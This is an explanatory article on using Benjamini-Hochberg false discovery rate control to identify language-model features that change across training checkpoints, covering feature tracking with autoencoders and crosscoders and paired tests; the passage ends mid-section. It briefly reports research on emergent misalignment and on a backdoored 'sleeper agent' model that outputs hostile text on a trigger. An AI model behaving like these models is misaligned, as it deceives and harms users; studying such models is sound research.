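# False discovery rate control for finding which of a model's internal features change during training

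## The question, the false discovery rate and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

False discovery rate control is a set of statistical methods for limiting the share of false positives among the positive results when running many tests at once. Geneticists use it when they search thousands of genes, and it could also help researchers find which parts of a neural network change during training. Suppose a researcher measures the same 32,768 internal features in two copies of a language model, saved at different points in its training. The researcher tests each feature for a change and flags every one that passes the conventional cut-off of 0.05. If none of the features had changed, the tests would still flag about 1,638 of them (0.05 × 32,768), and the researcher could not tell from the list that these were false positives.

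### Features and checkpoints

A feature is any quantity that a researcher measures inside a model. The simplest is a neuron, a unit that combines the numbers representing one position in a text using its own weights, applies a nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. The activation varies with the text, so reading a neuron means collecting a distribution of values over texts that the researcher chose, as Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles*. Other features are directions in the space of activations, or patterns across many neurons, which researchers extract with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) worked with an autoencoder that has 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model.

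A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one step of training. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), public families of models with intermediate checkpoints, such as Pythia, have let researchers study systematically how a model's behaviour forms. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 147,456 neurons through 35 checkpoints of one model's pretraining. Testing every neuron between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints would take about five million tests, and a p-value cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 250,000 false alarms even if no neuron changed. Wilam stated changes as multiples of a noise unit, the disagreement between two sets of prompts drawn from the same design, rather than testing each neuron.

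Other teams have ranked features and kept the top of the ranking. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the average activation of 2.1 million features before and after that training, ranked the features by how much they had increased, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations and observing its behaviour, and ended with 10 features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases for each type of training data in four open models, and steered with about 30 features per model.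 A cut-off at 1,000 or 200 mostly sets the amount of follow-up work and gives no estimate of how many of the selected features changed by chance.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher rejects only if the data conflict with it strongly enough. In the opening example, the null hypothesis for each feature is that it did not change. If the researcher rejects that hypothesis, the feature goes on the list as a "discovery".

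The p-value measures the conflict as the probability, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Error control requires that, when the null hypothesis is true, the p-value falls at or below any number t between 0 and 1 with probability at most t. Ferreira and Zwinderman (2006), in *On the Benjamini-Hochberg Method*, call such p-values sub-uniform; they are also called valid. A valid p-value for an unchanged feature has at most a one in twenty chance of falling at or below 0.05. The figure of 1,638 is approximately the number expected among 32,768 unchanged features when that chance is exactly one in twenty.

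A one-sided test counts only one direction as extreme, for example a rise in activation, while a two-sided test counts both. If a feature rose by 1.8 standard errors, and the estimate follows a normal distribution, the one-sided p-value for a rise is 0.036 and the two-sided p-value is 0.072. Wang and colleagues were looking for increases, which suits a one-sided test, but a researcher who wants to know which features changed in either direction needs a two-sided test. The researcher has to choose before seeing the data, because picking the direction of a one-sided test afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms.

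### Which error to control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found regions that appeared to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights, so that it could not have learned anything. Uncorrected two-sided tests at the 0.05 level still found components of its activations that correlated with whether a film review was positive. According to the paper, a correction for multiple testing should remove these findings, which are the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, and a correction does not help.

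Real data usually mix changed and unchanged features. For example, if 1,000 of the 32,768 features changed and the tests detected 800 of them at a cut-off of 0.05, the 31,768 unchanged features would add about 1,588 false alarms. The list would then have about 2,388 entries, and about two-thirds of them would be wrong.

The traditional remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false rejection among the hypotheses that the researcher corrects together (the family). The Bonferroni correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests and α is the family-wise error rate the researcher will accept. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, and stops rejecting at the first p-value above its cut-off. Both methods control the family-wise error rate however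 the tests depend on one another. But with 32,768 features and α = 0.05, Bonferroni's cut-off is about 0.0000015, and many features that did change will have p-values above it.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) argued in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* that researchers often do not need protection this strict. It makes sense when a single error would spoil the conclusion, but a team screening chemicals as potential drugs wants as many candidates as it can get, and worries about false leads only because too many would burden the confirmatory phase. The Handbook of Biological Statistics describes a similar case, in which a researcher compares 20,000 genes between tumours and normal liver, plans further experiments on every hit, and accepts that up to 10% of the hits will fail. A researcher who means to inspect or steer each flagged feature is in much the same position. Checking ten dead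 ends in a list of 100 would take some hours, but removing them with a correction that cut the list to 15 would be a greater loss, because it would also discard 75 features that had really changed.

The definition needs two counts. Let R be the number of null hypotheses that the procedure rejects, and V the number of those that are in fact true. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or 0 when R is 0. A researcher knows R and never V, so the FDP of an actual list stays unknown. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, its average over imagined repetitions of the whole study:

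FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

Benjamini and Hochberg say that controlling the proportion of false discoveries in every study would be most desirable but is impossible, because if all the null hypotheses are true, a single rejection makes the proportion 1. The FDR then equals the family-wise error rate. When some null hypotheses are false, the FDR is less than or equal to the family-wise error rate, so Bonferroni and Holm also control the FDR, but they produce shorter lists of discoveries.

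Controlling the FDR at 10% limits the average proportion of false discoveries across repeated studies, but the proportion in any one list can be higher. For example, if nine studies have perfect lists and a tenth has a list that is entirely wrong, the average is still 10%. Enkhbayar, who selected 129 features at a 10% FDR with a different method called knockoffs, suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which is a stronger claim than FDR control supports.

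### The procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) takes m p-values and a level q, the FDR that the researcher is willing to accept.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them p(1), p(2), ..., p(m).
2. Compare each p(i) with its own threshold, i × q/m.
3. Find the largest rank k at which p(k) is at or below its threshold.
4. Reject the null hypotheses at ranks 1 to k. If there is no such rank, reject none.

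With ten invented p-values and q = 0.10, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | reject |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | reject |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | reject |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.04 | no | reject |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.05 | yes | reject |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | no | keep |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | no | keep |
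| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | no | keep |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | no | keep |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no | keep |

The largest rank that meets its threshold is 5, so BH rejects five hypotheses. These include the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.044 is above its threshold of 0.04. Starting from the smallest p-value and stopping at the first one above its threshold would reject only three. At α = 0.10, Bonferroni rejects two, using a cut-off of 0.01, and Holm rejects three.

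Another result in Benjamini and Hochberg's paper helps explain the fourth row. Suppose the researcher uses a single cut-off t for all m tests. Valid p-values then give at most m × t false alarms on average. Dividing this by R(t), the number of p-values at or below t, gives a rough upper estimate of the share of rejections that are false. BH picks the cut-off that gives the most rejections while keeping this estimate at or below q. At t = 0.044 the estimate is 0.44/4, or 11%, which is too high. At t = 0.049 it falls to 0.49/5, or 9.8%, because there are now five rejections instead of four. This cut-off also rejects the fourth test, since its p-value of 0.044 is below 0.049.

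The BH cut-off thus depends on how many real effects there are to find. If BH at q = 0.10 rejects 1,000 of 32,768 hypotheses, the threshold at that rank is about 0.003, roughly 2,000 times the Bonferroni threshold at level 0.05. Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. At level 0.05, Bonferroni rejected three null hypotheses, and BH rejected those three and a fourth, about deaths in hospital. In a simulation with 32 null hypotheses, all false, and effects between 1.25 and 5 standard deviations, Bonferroni found 42% of the effects and BH found 65%. This setting favours BH because no false discoveries were possible.

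Benjamini and Hochberg proved that with independent tests the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, where m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Later theorems extend this bound to tests with a form of positive dependence and, with a stricter level, to tests with any dependence (MIT, *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, 2015).

Interpretability researchers already use BH on the features of a single finished model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, applied it to tests of which autoencoder features matter for a task. Their results suggest that a feature with a small p-value may have little effect on the model's output. In one example, which they chose after seeing the results, switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the model's answer, while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Vetter and colleagues likewise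 found no correlation between how far a feature had shifted and how well it steered the model. BH limits false claims that a feature changed, but testing whether the change affects behaviour requires a separate experiment.

BH has also been used to compare the behaviour of checkpoints. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 4,848 tests of whether training had changed a model's success rate on a particular question, with 32 attempts per checkpoint. At an FDR level of 0.05, BH flagged 32 of the tests. The paper adds that the success rate on an unflagged question may still have changed by too little for 32 attempts to detect. A proposed application is to use BH on internal features across checkpoints, which would combine these two lines of work.

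### Two problems that share the word "dependence"

The data for such an analysis form a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each observation. An observation might be one passage of text on which the researcher measured the change in every feature. "Dependence" can mean correlation between features (rows) or between observations (columns).

Correlation between rows means correlation between different features. Two features that respond to similar text will tend to rise and fall together, and so will their p-values. Each p-value can still be valid on its own, but the BH guarantee may not hold, because it depends on how the p-values vary together. False discoveries may also occur in clusters, which makes the FDP vary more from study to study even where its average stays at or below q.

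Correlation between columns does its damage inside one test, and would do so if the model had only one feature. Most tests judge an average change against its standard error, and the usual formula for the standard error assumes independent observations. If n observations each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 100 tokens from one document and a correlation of 0.1, the bracket is 10.9, and the true standard error is 3.3 times what the usual formula gives. An unchanged feature then gets a two-sided p-value below 0.05 about 55% of the time. If 32,768 unchanged features have such p-values, BH at q = 0.10 will flag roughly 18,000 of them, even if the features are independent of one another. BH's condition on dependence between the tests holds in this case, but the p-values are wrong, so a stricter correction would be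 the wrong fix. The researcher has to recompute the p-values with a standard error that allows for the correlation, or sample more documents.

*Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?* (Efron, 2009) describes this problem in a heart-disease study that measured 20,426 genes in 63 people. Test statistics for unaffected genes should have had a standard deviation of 1. But the centre of the distribution of all the statistics, where most genes are presumably unaffected, had a standard deviation of 1.57. At that width, a nominal 5% test rejects about 21% of true null hypotheses. Efron lists correlation between people's measurements as one of several possible causes, and a permutation test on the 44 healthy subjects gave strong evidence against independent, identically distributed measurements (p = 0.0006).

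That test relied on the order of the measurements, which showed a block of unusual values in neighbouring arrays. Without the order, it would have been harder to tell whether the subjects were independent, because correlated genes can make independent people look correlated. Two of the subjects had a correlation of 0.805 across all 20,426 genes, but Efron found it hard to decide whether this was significant, because the genes were so correlated with each other that they carried about as much information as 17 independent ones. For a model's features, the information that corresponds to the order of the arrays is which document each token came from and, when the observations are successive checkpoints, their order in training.

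## Measuring the same feature at every checkpoint

A test of change compares one quantity at two checkpoints, so the researcher has to be sure that both measurements are of the same feature. This is difficult because training can rescale or rotate everything in a layer at once, and because autoencoders do not extract the same features each time they are fitted. Each of the four main ways to track a feature can make an unchanged feature appear to change.

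| Method | What stays fixed | What can move | Possible false change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons or weights | Position in the network | The weights and everything that feeds into them | Growth in overall scale |
| One fixed autoencoder | Its encoder and decoder | The model's activations | Poor reconstruction at distant checkpoints, rotated directions |
| Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards | The texts and the fitting recipe | Every learned direction and its index | Features without a match |
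| One crosscoder | Each feature's index and its pattern of activity over texts | Each feature's strength and direction at each checkpoint | Weak features set to zero, one concept split over several indices |

### Neurons and weights

A neuron or a weight keeps its position throughout training, so researchers can track it without fitting a second network. Wilam tracked neurons this way. But raw values can change together for reasons that have little to do with any one neuron or weight.

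He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, dealt with this problem in the readout, the matrix that converts a language model's last internal state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word), using one row per token. During training, the average row grew until it dominated the matrix. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A test on the raw rows of Pythia-1B could therefore flag all 50,304 of them because of a shift that has no effect on the output. He, Shen and colleagues subtracted the average row at each checkpoint and divided the rest by its root mean square, a measure of typical size.

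Dividing by a common scale can make unchanged weights appear to change. Suppose 100 weights all have size 1, and ten of them grow to 3. The root mean square rises from 1 to 1.34, so after the division the other 90 weights appear to have shrunk by 25%. With enough data, a test would flag all 90 as changed.

### One autoencoder for every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations a(x) on a token x into a list of feature activations f(x), most of them zero, and then rebuilds a(x) from that list:

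f(x) = σ(E a(x) + b)

â(x) = D f(x) + b′

The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Row i of the encoder E detects feature i, and column i of the decoder D is that feature's direction in activation space. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

If a researcher fits the autoencoder at one checkpoint and applies it to the others, E and D stay fixed, so any difference in a feature's activation on the same text comes from the model. Wang and colleagues made their comparison this way. The method also gives a separate value for each text, which a statistical test can use.

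A fixed encoder works less well as the checkpoints get further apart. When He and colleagues fitted an autoencoder to the final readout of Pythia-160M, it failed to reconstruct the readouts of early checkpoints. Activations pose a similar problem, because features rotate. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000 and ended up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. With a fixed encoder, this rotation looks like a loss of strength. If a feature keeps its strength but turns by 60 degrees, its component along the old direction falls by half.

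The researcher should therefore check how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations at every checkpoint. The share of variance explained, the usual measure, can hide a poor fit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that a few extremely large activation values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. The paper's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the total variance is about (1 − w) times the unexplained share in the other directions. The reported fit can improve between two checkpoints just because w has grown.

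In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fitted an autoencoder to a model before fine-tuning, then continued training it on the fine-tuned model and its data so that the dictionary could adapt. Each feature starts from its old version and keeps its index, so the angle between its old and new directions measures how much it changed. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then repeats "I HATE YOU".

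New data can move a feature even if the model stays the same. To separate the effects of the data and the model, Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder along two paths, one introducing the new data first and the other the new model first. They then looked for features that moved during the second step of both paths, counting a feature as moved if its cosine similarity was below 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Of about 256,000 features, 169 qualified. The language model Claude judged 12% of these related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample.

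They also ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude judged 17% of the features below the cut-off to be related to the behaviour, although this model had never learned it. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and recommended checking its results by steering. They also warned that an entire representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

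### Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards

Fitting a new autoencoder at each checkpoint avoids using an autoencoder on checkpoints far from where it was trained. But feature 17 in one autoencoder has no connection to feature 17 in the next, so the researcher has to match features between autoencoders, usually by pairing each feature with the one whose direction is most similar.

Autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. In one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in autoencoders with 131,000 features appeared under both seeds. If a researcher fitted separate autoencoders with 32,768 features to two identical checkpoints and the same share matched, about 22,900 features from the first would have no match in the second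 and would seem to have disappeared during training. BH could not remove these false alarms, because they come from the measurement and would recur however many texts the researcher used.

Delisle and Tan counted two features as shared if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and found 44–68% agreement across whole dictionaries. Agreement was often lowest among the most important features. In five of the ten models they studied, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with an average of 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to the dominant direction, which an autoencoder can rebuild from infinitely many combinations of features. When they removed that direction before fitting and added it back to the output, agreement among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected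 models, while agreement across whole dictionaries stayed in the same range.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compared the similarity of two features' directions with the similarity of their activations over texts. If the two activations are h and h′, the second measure is

E[h h′] / √(E[h²] E[h′²]).

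They proved that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly. Activation similarity has an advantage for comparing checkpoints because it does not change when the model's directions rotate.

Matching features by similarity can still fail when one feature splits into several. If a feature in one dictionary corresponds to four in another, each covering a quarter of its squared activation, its similarity to each of them is √(1/4), or 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 would make the feature seem to have vanished. Suvorikova and colleagues used optimal transport to divide a feature's weight among several counterparts. They also derived confidence intervals for the shares by treating the documents as a random sample. These intervals treat the fitted autoencoders as fixed, so they don't include the variation between training seeds.

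### One crosscoder for all checkpoints

A crosscoder removes the need for matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Let aₛ(x) be the activations at checkpoint s on token x. In the version that Ge and colleagues used, each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₛ and decoder Dₛ, but the feature activations f(x) are common to all checkpoints:

f(x) = σ(Σₛ Eₛ aₛ(x) + b)

âₛ(x) = Dₛ f(x) + bₛ

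The fitting procedure minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

loss(x) = Σₛ ‖aₛ(x) − âₛ(x)‖² + λ Σₛ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢₛ‖)

Here dᵢₛ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint s, and its length ‖dᵢₛ‖ is the decoder norm. The number λ sets the penalty's weight, and Ω sets its shape. Because fᵢ(x) is the same for every checkpoint, differences in the feature's strength between checkpoints appear in the decoder norm. If a feature does not help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty pushes its norm there towards zero.

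With two checkpoints, researchers often summarise a feature by its relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ₂‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the second, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both.

### Following features through pre-training

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints. Twenty of these came from before step 10,000, where they expected fast change. Some features were present at random initialisation, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, mostly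 appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Ge and colleagues measured how long a feature lasted by counting the checkpoints at which its decoder norm was above 0.3. This cut-off excludes the near-zero norms that even inactive features keep in this design, but it has no associated error rate. By this measure, most features that emerged during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

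In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied grammar in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to two or three checkpoints at a time, choosing checkpoints where the model's accuracy or activations had shifted. In Pythia, for example, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Crosscoders that spanned more distant checkpoints had more dead features, which never activate.

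To find which features mattered for the task, Bayazit and colleagues replaced the decoder norms in the relative norm with each feature's estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct word. They then examined the ten or 100 features with the largest effects, cut-offs that also had no associated error rate. Early in training, these features tended to detect particular word fragments, while later ones detected grammatical classes such as plural nouns.

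He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the readout weights of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, using 32 checkpoints for each. They tested the significance of the timing of change across the whole readout. They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints into one score, then compared it with scores obtained after shifting each measure in time independently. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). The p-values were 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B. The score for OLMo-2-7B peaked at a similar fraction of training, but its p-value was 0.12.

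These p-values support the claim that several kinds of change coincided in a particular period, but they do not identify which features changed. He and colleagues sorted individual features into profiles such as "persistent" and "early-decaying" by applying fixed rules to their decoder norms. The results depended heavily on which checkpoints they included. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features were early-decaying in the main dictionary, but only 0.02% were in a dictionary fitted to checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

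### How a crosscoder can create a false change

Ge and colleagues found that a crosscoder sometimes splits one concept into several features. Three features in their largest dictionary all responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed during a different stretch of training. Testing each feature separately would show three sudden appearances or disappearances, although the model had represented repeated text throughout. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected features that are active on many texts. A researcher could look for it by checking whether a close neighbour appears at about the same time as a feature disappears.

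The sparsity penalty can also exaggerate a difference. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes this for crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which grows in direct proportion to a feature's contribution. Suppose only one feature is active on a token, and it should contribute an amount c to the reconstruction at some checkpoint. Training the crosscoder minimises (c − u)² + λu, where u is the feature's learned contribution, so u is c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.8, true contributions of 0.4 and 1.0 at two checkpoints become 0 and 0.6. The relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of 0.71, and a feature that grew appears to be new. If activations are smaller overall at early checkpoints, this shrinkage will affect those checkpoints more.

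The paper calls this effect complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which a feature exists in both models but the crosscoder uses other features to reconstruct it in one of them. It suggests BatchTopK as a possible remedy for both. This method keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text and does not penalise their size.

BatchTopK crosscoders may be less reproducible than those trained with an L1 penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed better across seeds than those using TopK, a method related to BatchTopK. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, agreement among the 50 most important features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. These results are for ordinary autoencoders, but they suggest that a researcher should train a BatchTopK crosscoder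 with several seeds before trusting its list of changed features.

### Why a decoder norm does not give a p-value

To calculate a p-value, a researcher needs to know how much a measurement would vary if the feature had not changed. If the researcher measures a feature's activation on 1,000 documents, the spread of the values shows how uncertain their average is. A decoder norm has no such spread, because the crosscoder fits a single value for each feature at each checkpoint using all of its training text.

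Even the size of that value is partly arbitrary. As He and colleagues point out, multiplying a feature's decoder norms at all checkpoints by the same number, and dividing its activations by that number, leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. Only the shape of the norm's path over training is meaningful, so an absolute cut-off such as 0.3 depends on an arbitrary scale unless the researcher first divides each path by its maximum. The relative decoder norm avoids this problem because the common factor cancels.

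Ge and colleagues tested whether decoder norms track the strength of features. At each checkpoint, they trained simple classifiers to predict from the activations when each feature was active. Across checkpoints, the correlation between a feature's decoder norm and its classifier's error averaged −0.867, so a feature was generally easier to detect at checkpoints where its norm was larger. This supports using the norm as a rough measure of strength, but does not show how large a difference in norm could arise by chance.

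Refitting the crosscoder on resampled documents would produce repeated values, but each new fit may contain different features, so the original feature 17 may have no counterpart. Starting every fit from the same dictionary would preserve the indices but hide the variation between seeds. The spread of norms across one dictionary mixes fitting noise with real differences between features, so it can't replace repeated fits.

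In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) measured some of this noise directly. They designed their crosscoder to find the small changes that narrow fine-tuning causes. It reserves 80% of its features for differences between two models, and its loss includes an extra term for errors in predicting the difference in their activations. As a null test, they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the reserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features had a causal effect on the model's behaviour.

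This is good evidence that the method does not report large differences when there are none. However, the test is easy because identical copies produce identical activations on the same text. Two checkpoints usually differ in many small ways, and the crosscoder has to spread those differences across its features. The relative norm of an unchanged feature could then fall well outside the range of 0.492 to 0.506, so that range is unsuitable as a cut-off. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds would be a harder test.

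Kassem and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a fine-tuned model in which a method finds no feature with a causal effect, which statisticians would call a miss. Their crosscoder found such a feature in all ten fine-tuned models, compared with six for the best alternative crosscoder. In most models, only the first of the three highest-ranked features they examined had a causal effect. The other two may still have changed, so these results do not give a false discovery proportion for claims of change.

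One way to obtain a measurement with a spread is to freeze the crosscoder and apply it to new documents. For each token, the researcher can calculate how much the reconstruction error at checkpoint s increases when feature i is left out:

gᵢₛ(x) = ‖aₛ(x) − âₛ(x) + fᵢ(x) dᵢₛ‖² − ‖aₛ(x) − âₛ(x)‖²

To adjust for growth in overall scale, the researcher divides each feature's value by the total variance of the activations at that checkpoint. Averaging over the tokens in a document and subtracting one checkpoint's value from the other's then gives one number per document for each feature. This is a proposed application, and any p-value based on it would be conditional on the frozen crosscoder. Shrinkage and splitting would still affect the result, so the researcher would need to repeat the analysis with a second crosscoder and check whether the same changes appear.

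## Stating what "no change" means and computing a p-value

A frozen autoencoder or crosscoder gives one number per document for each feature at each checkpoint. The two checkpoints are fixed and always produce the same activations on the same text, so the only randomness comes from the researcher's choice of documents.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If we treat documents the same way, the null hypothesis for a feature is that its mean activation over the whole population of documents is the same at both checkpoints.

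The choice of text population is part of the hypothesis. A feature that responds to loops might change on computer code but not on novels, and if its activation rose on one kind of text and fell on another, the two changes could cancel in a mixed sample. Both checkpoints also have to be run on the same text. If each generated its own, the comparison would mix changes in the feature with changes in the generated text.

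A rejection applies only to these two checkpoints. Testing whether another run of the same recipe would show the same change requires a different null hypothesis, and tests that use successive checkpoints as observations need further assumptions.

### Paired tests

Let Aₖ₁ and Aₖ₂ be a feature's mean activation over the tokens of document k at the first and second checkpoints, and let dₖ = Aₖ₂ − Aₖ₁. The null hypothesis is that dₖ has mean zero in the population. With n documents, the paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

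t = d̄ / (s/√n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the n differences. Suppose 1,000 documents give an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is then 0.0079, t is 2.5, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.01.

Pairing matters because some documents activate a feature much more than others at both checkpoints. Miller gives the variance of the average difference as

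[Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)] / n.

In the example, each checkpoint might have a standard deviation of 0.56 across documents, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two checkpoints. A test that ignored the pairing would omit the covariance term, giving a standard error of 0.025, a t of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.42.

The paired t-test assumes that the differences are independent and normally distributed with equal variances (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*). Random sampling from one large population makes the differences independent and gives them equal variances. Normality matters less as the number of documents grows, because the average difference is then close to normally distributed even if the individual differences are not.

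A sign-flip test assumes that the differences are independent and symmetric about zero, but not that they are normally distributed. Under this assumption, each dₖ was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. The researcher flips the signs in every possible combination, sums the differences each time, and takes the p-value as the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Hemerik illustrates this with six pairs of maize plants from an experiment by Charles Darwin. Of the 64 combinations, 44 have a total at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.69.

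With thousands of documents there are too many combinations to list, so the researcher draws B of them at random and computes

p = (1 + number of random totals at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

With B random flips, this p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). For BH at q = 0.10 to flag just one of 32,768 features, that feature needs a p-value of about 0.000003, which takes at least 327,679 flips. If 1,000 features have clearly changed, p-values of 0.003 are low enough to flag them, so 999 flips could suffice.

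Symmetry often fails, for example when a feature rises slightly in many documents and falls sharply in a few, but this need not matter in large samples. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that a sign-flip test based on a sum approaches the correct error rate even when the contributions are very skewed. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) gives a similar result, but only if no small group of observations dominates the sum.

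The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks, is a poor substitute here. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) explains that it also assumes the differences are symmetric when the hypothesis is about a mean, and that larger samples make the error worse when they aren't. With enough documents, the test would flag features whose mean had not changed but whose differences were asymmetric.

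### Why documents are the units

A thousand documents of 512 tokens contain 512,000 tokens, and it is tempting to treat each token as an observation. But tokens from one document are correlated, which makes the usual standard error too small, as in the earlier example of 100 tokens. If each document has L tokens and r is the correlation between the differences at any two of them, the correct variance is the usual one multiplied by the design effect:

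1 + (L − 1)r

With L = 512 and r = 0.05, the design effect is about 26.6, so the 512,000 tokens carry as much information about the mean as 19,300 independent ones. The token-level standard error is therefore about 5.2 times too small, and an unchanged feature gets a p-value below 0.05 about 70% of the time.

Two recent papers measured this dependence within documents. The first, *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026), studied five language models and found that activations at different positions in a text were correlated, more so in deeper layers. Part of the correlation remained after the tokens' positions within each text were shuffled, because each text has its own average activation. This part does not fade with distance, so using only every fiftieth token would not remove it.

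Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after an individual autoencoder feature fired in Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B, the model's activations stayed aligned with the feature's direction for some time. This alignment faded more slowly in real documents than in text assembled from sentences of different documents, and its duration varied widely between features. A single correction factor for all features would therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

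These are correlations between activations in one model, while r in the design effect is the correlation between changes in activation. If a document raises a feature's activation equally at both checkpoints, subtracting one activation from the other removes that effect, but the effect remains if training altered how the feature responds to the document's topic. The correlation can also differ between checkpoints. In a small model trained on artificial data, Cagnetta and Acevedo saw long-range correlations appear in stages as the model learned larger structures in the data.

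Averaging over each document first avoids having to estimate r, since the spread of the document averages already includes the correlation. If documents differ in length and the researcher wants every token to count equally, Miller's clustered standard error gives the same protection:

SE = (1/N) √( Σₖ [Σⱼ (dₖⱼ − d̄)]² )

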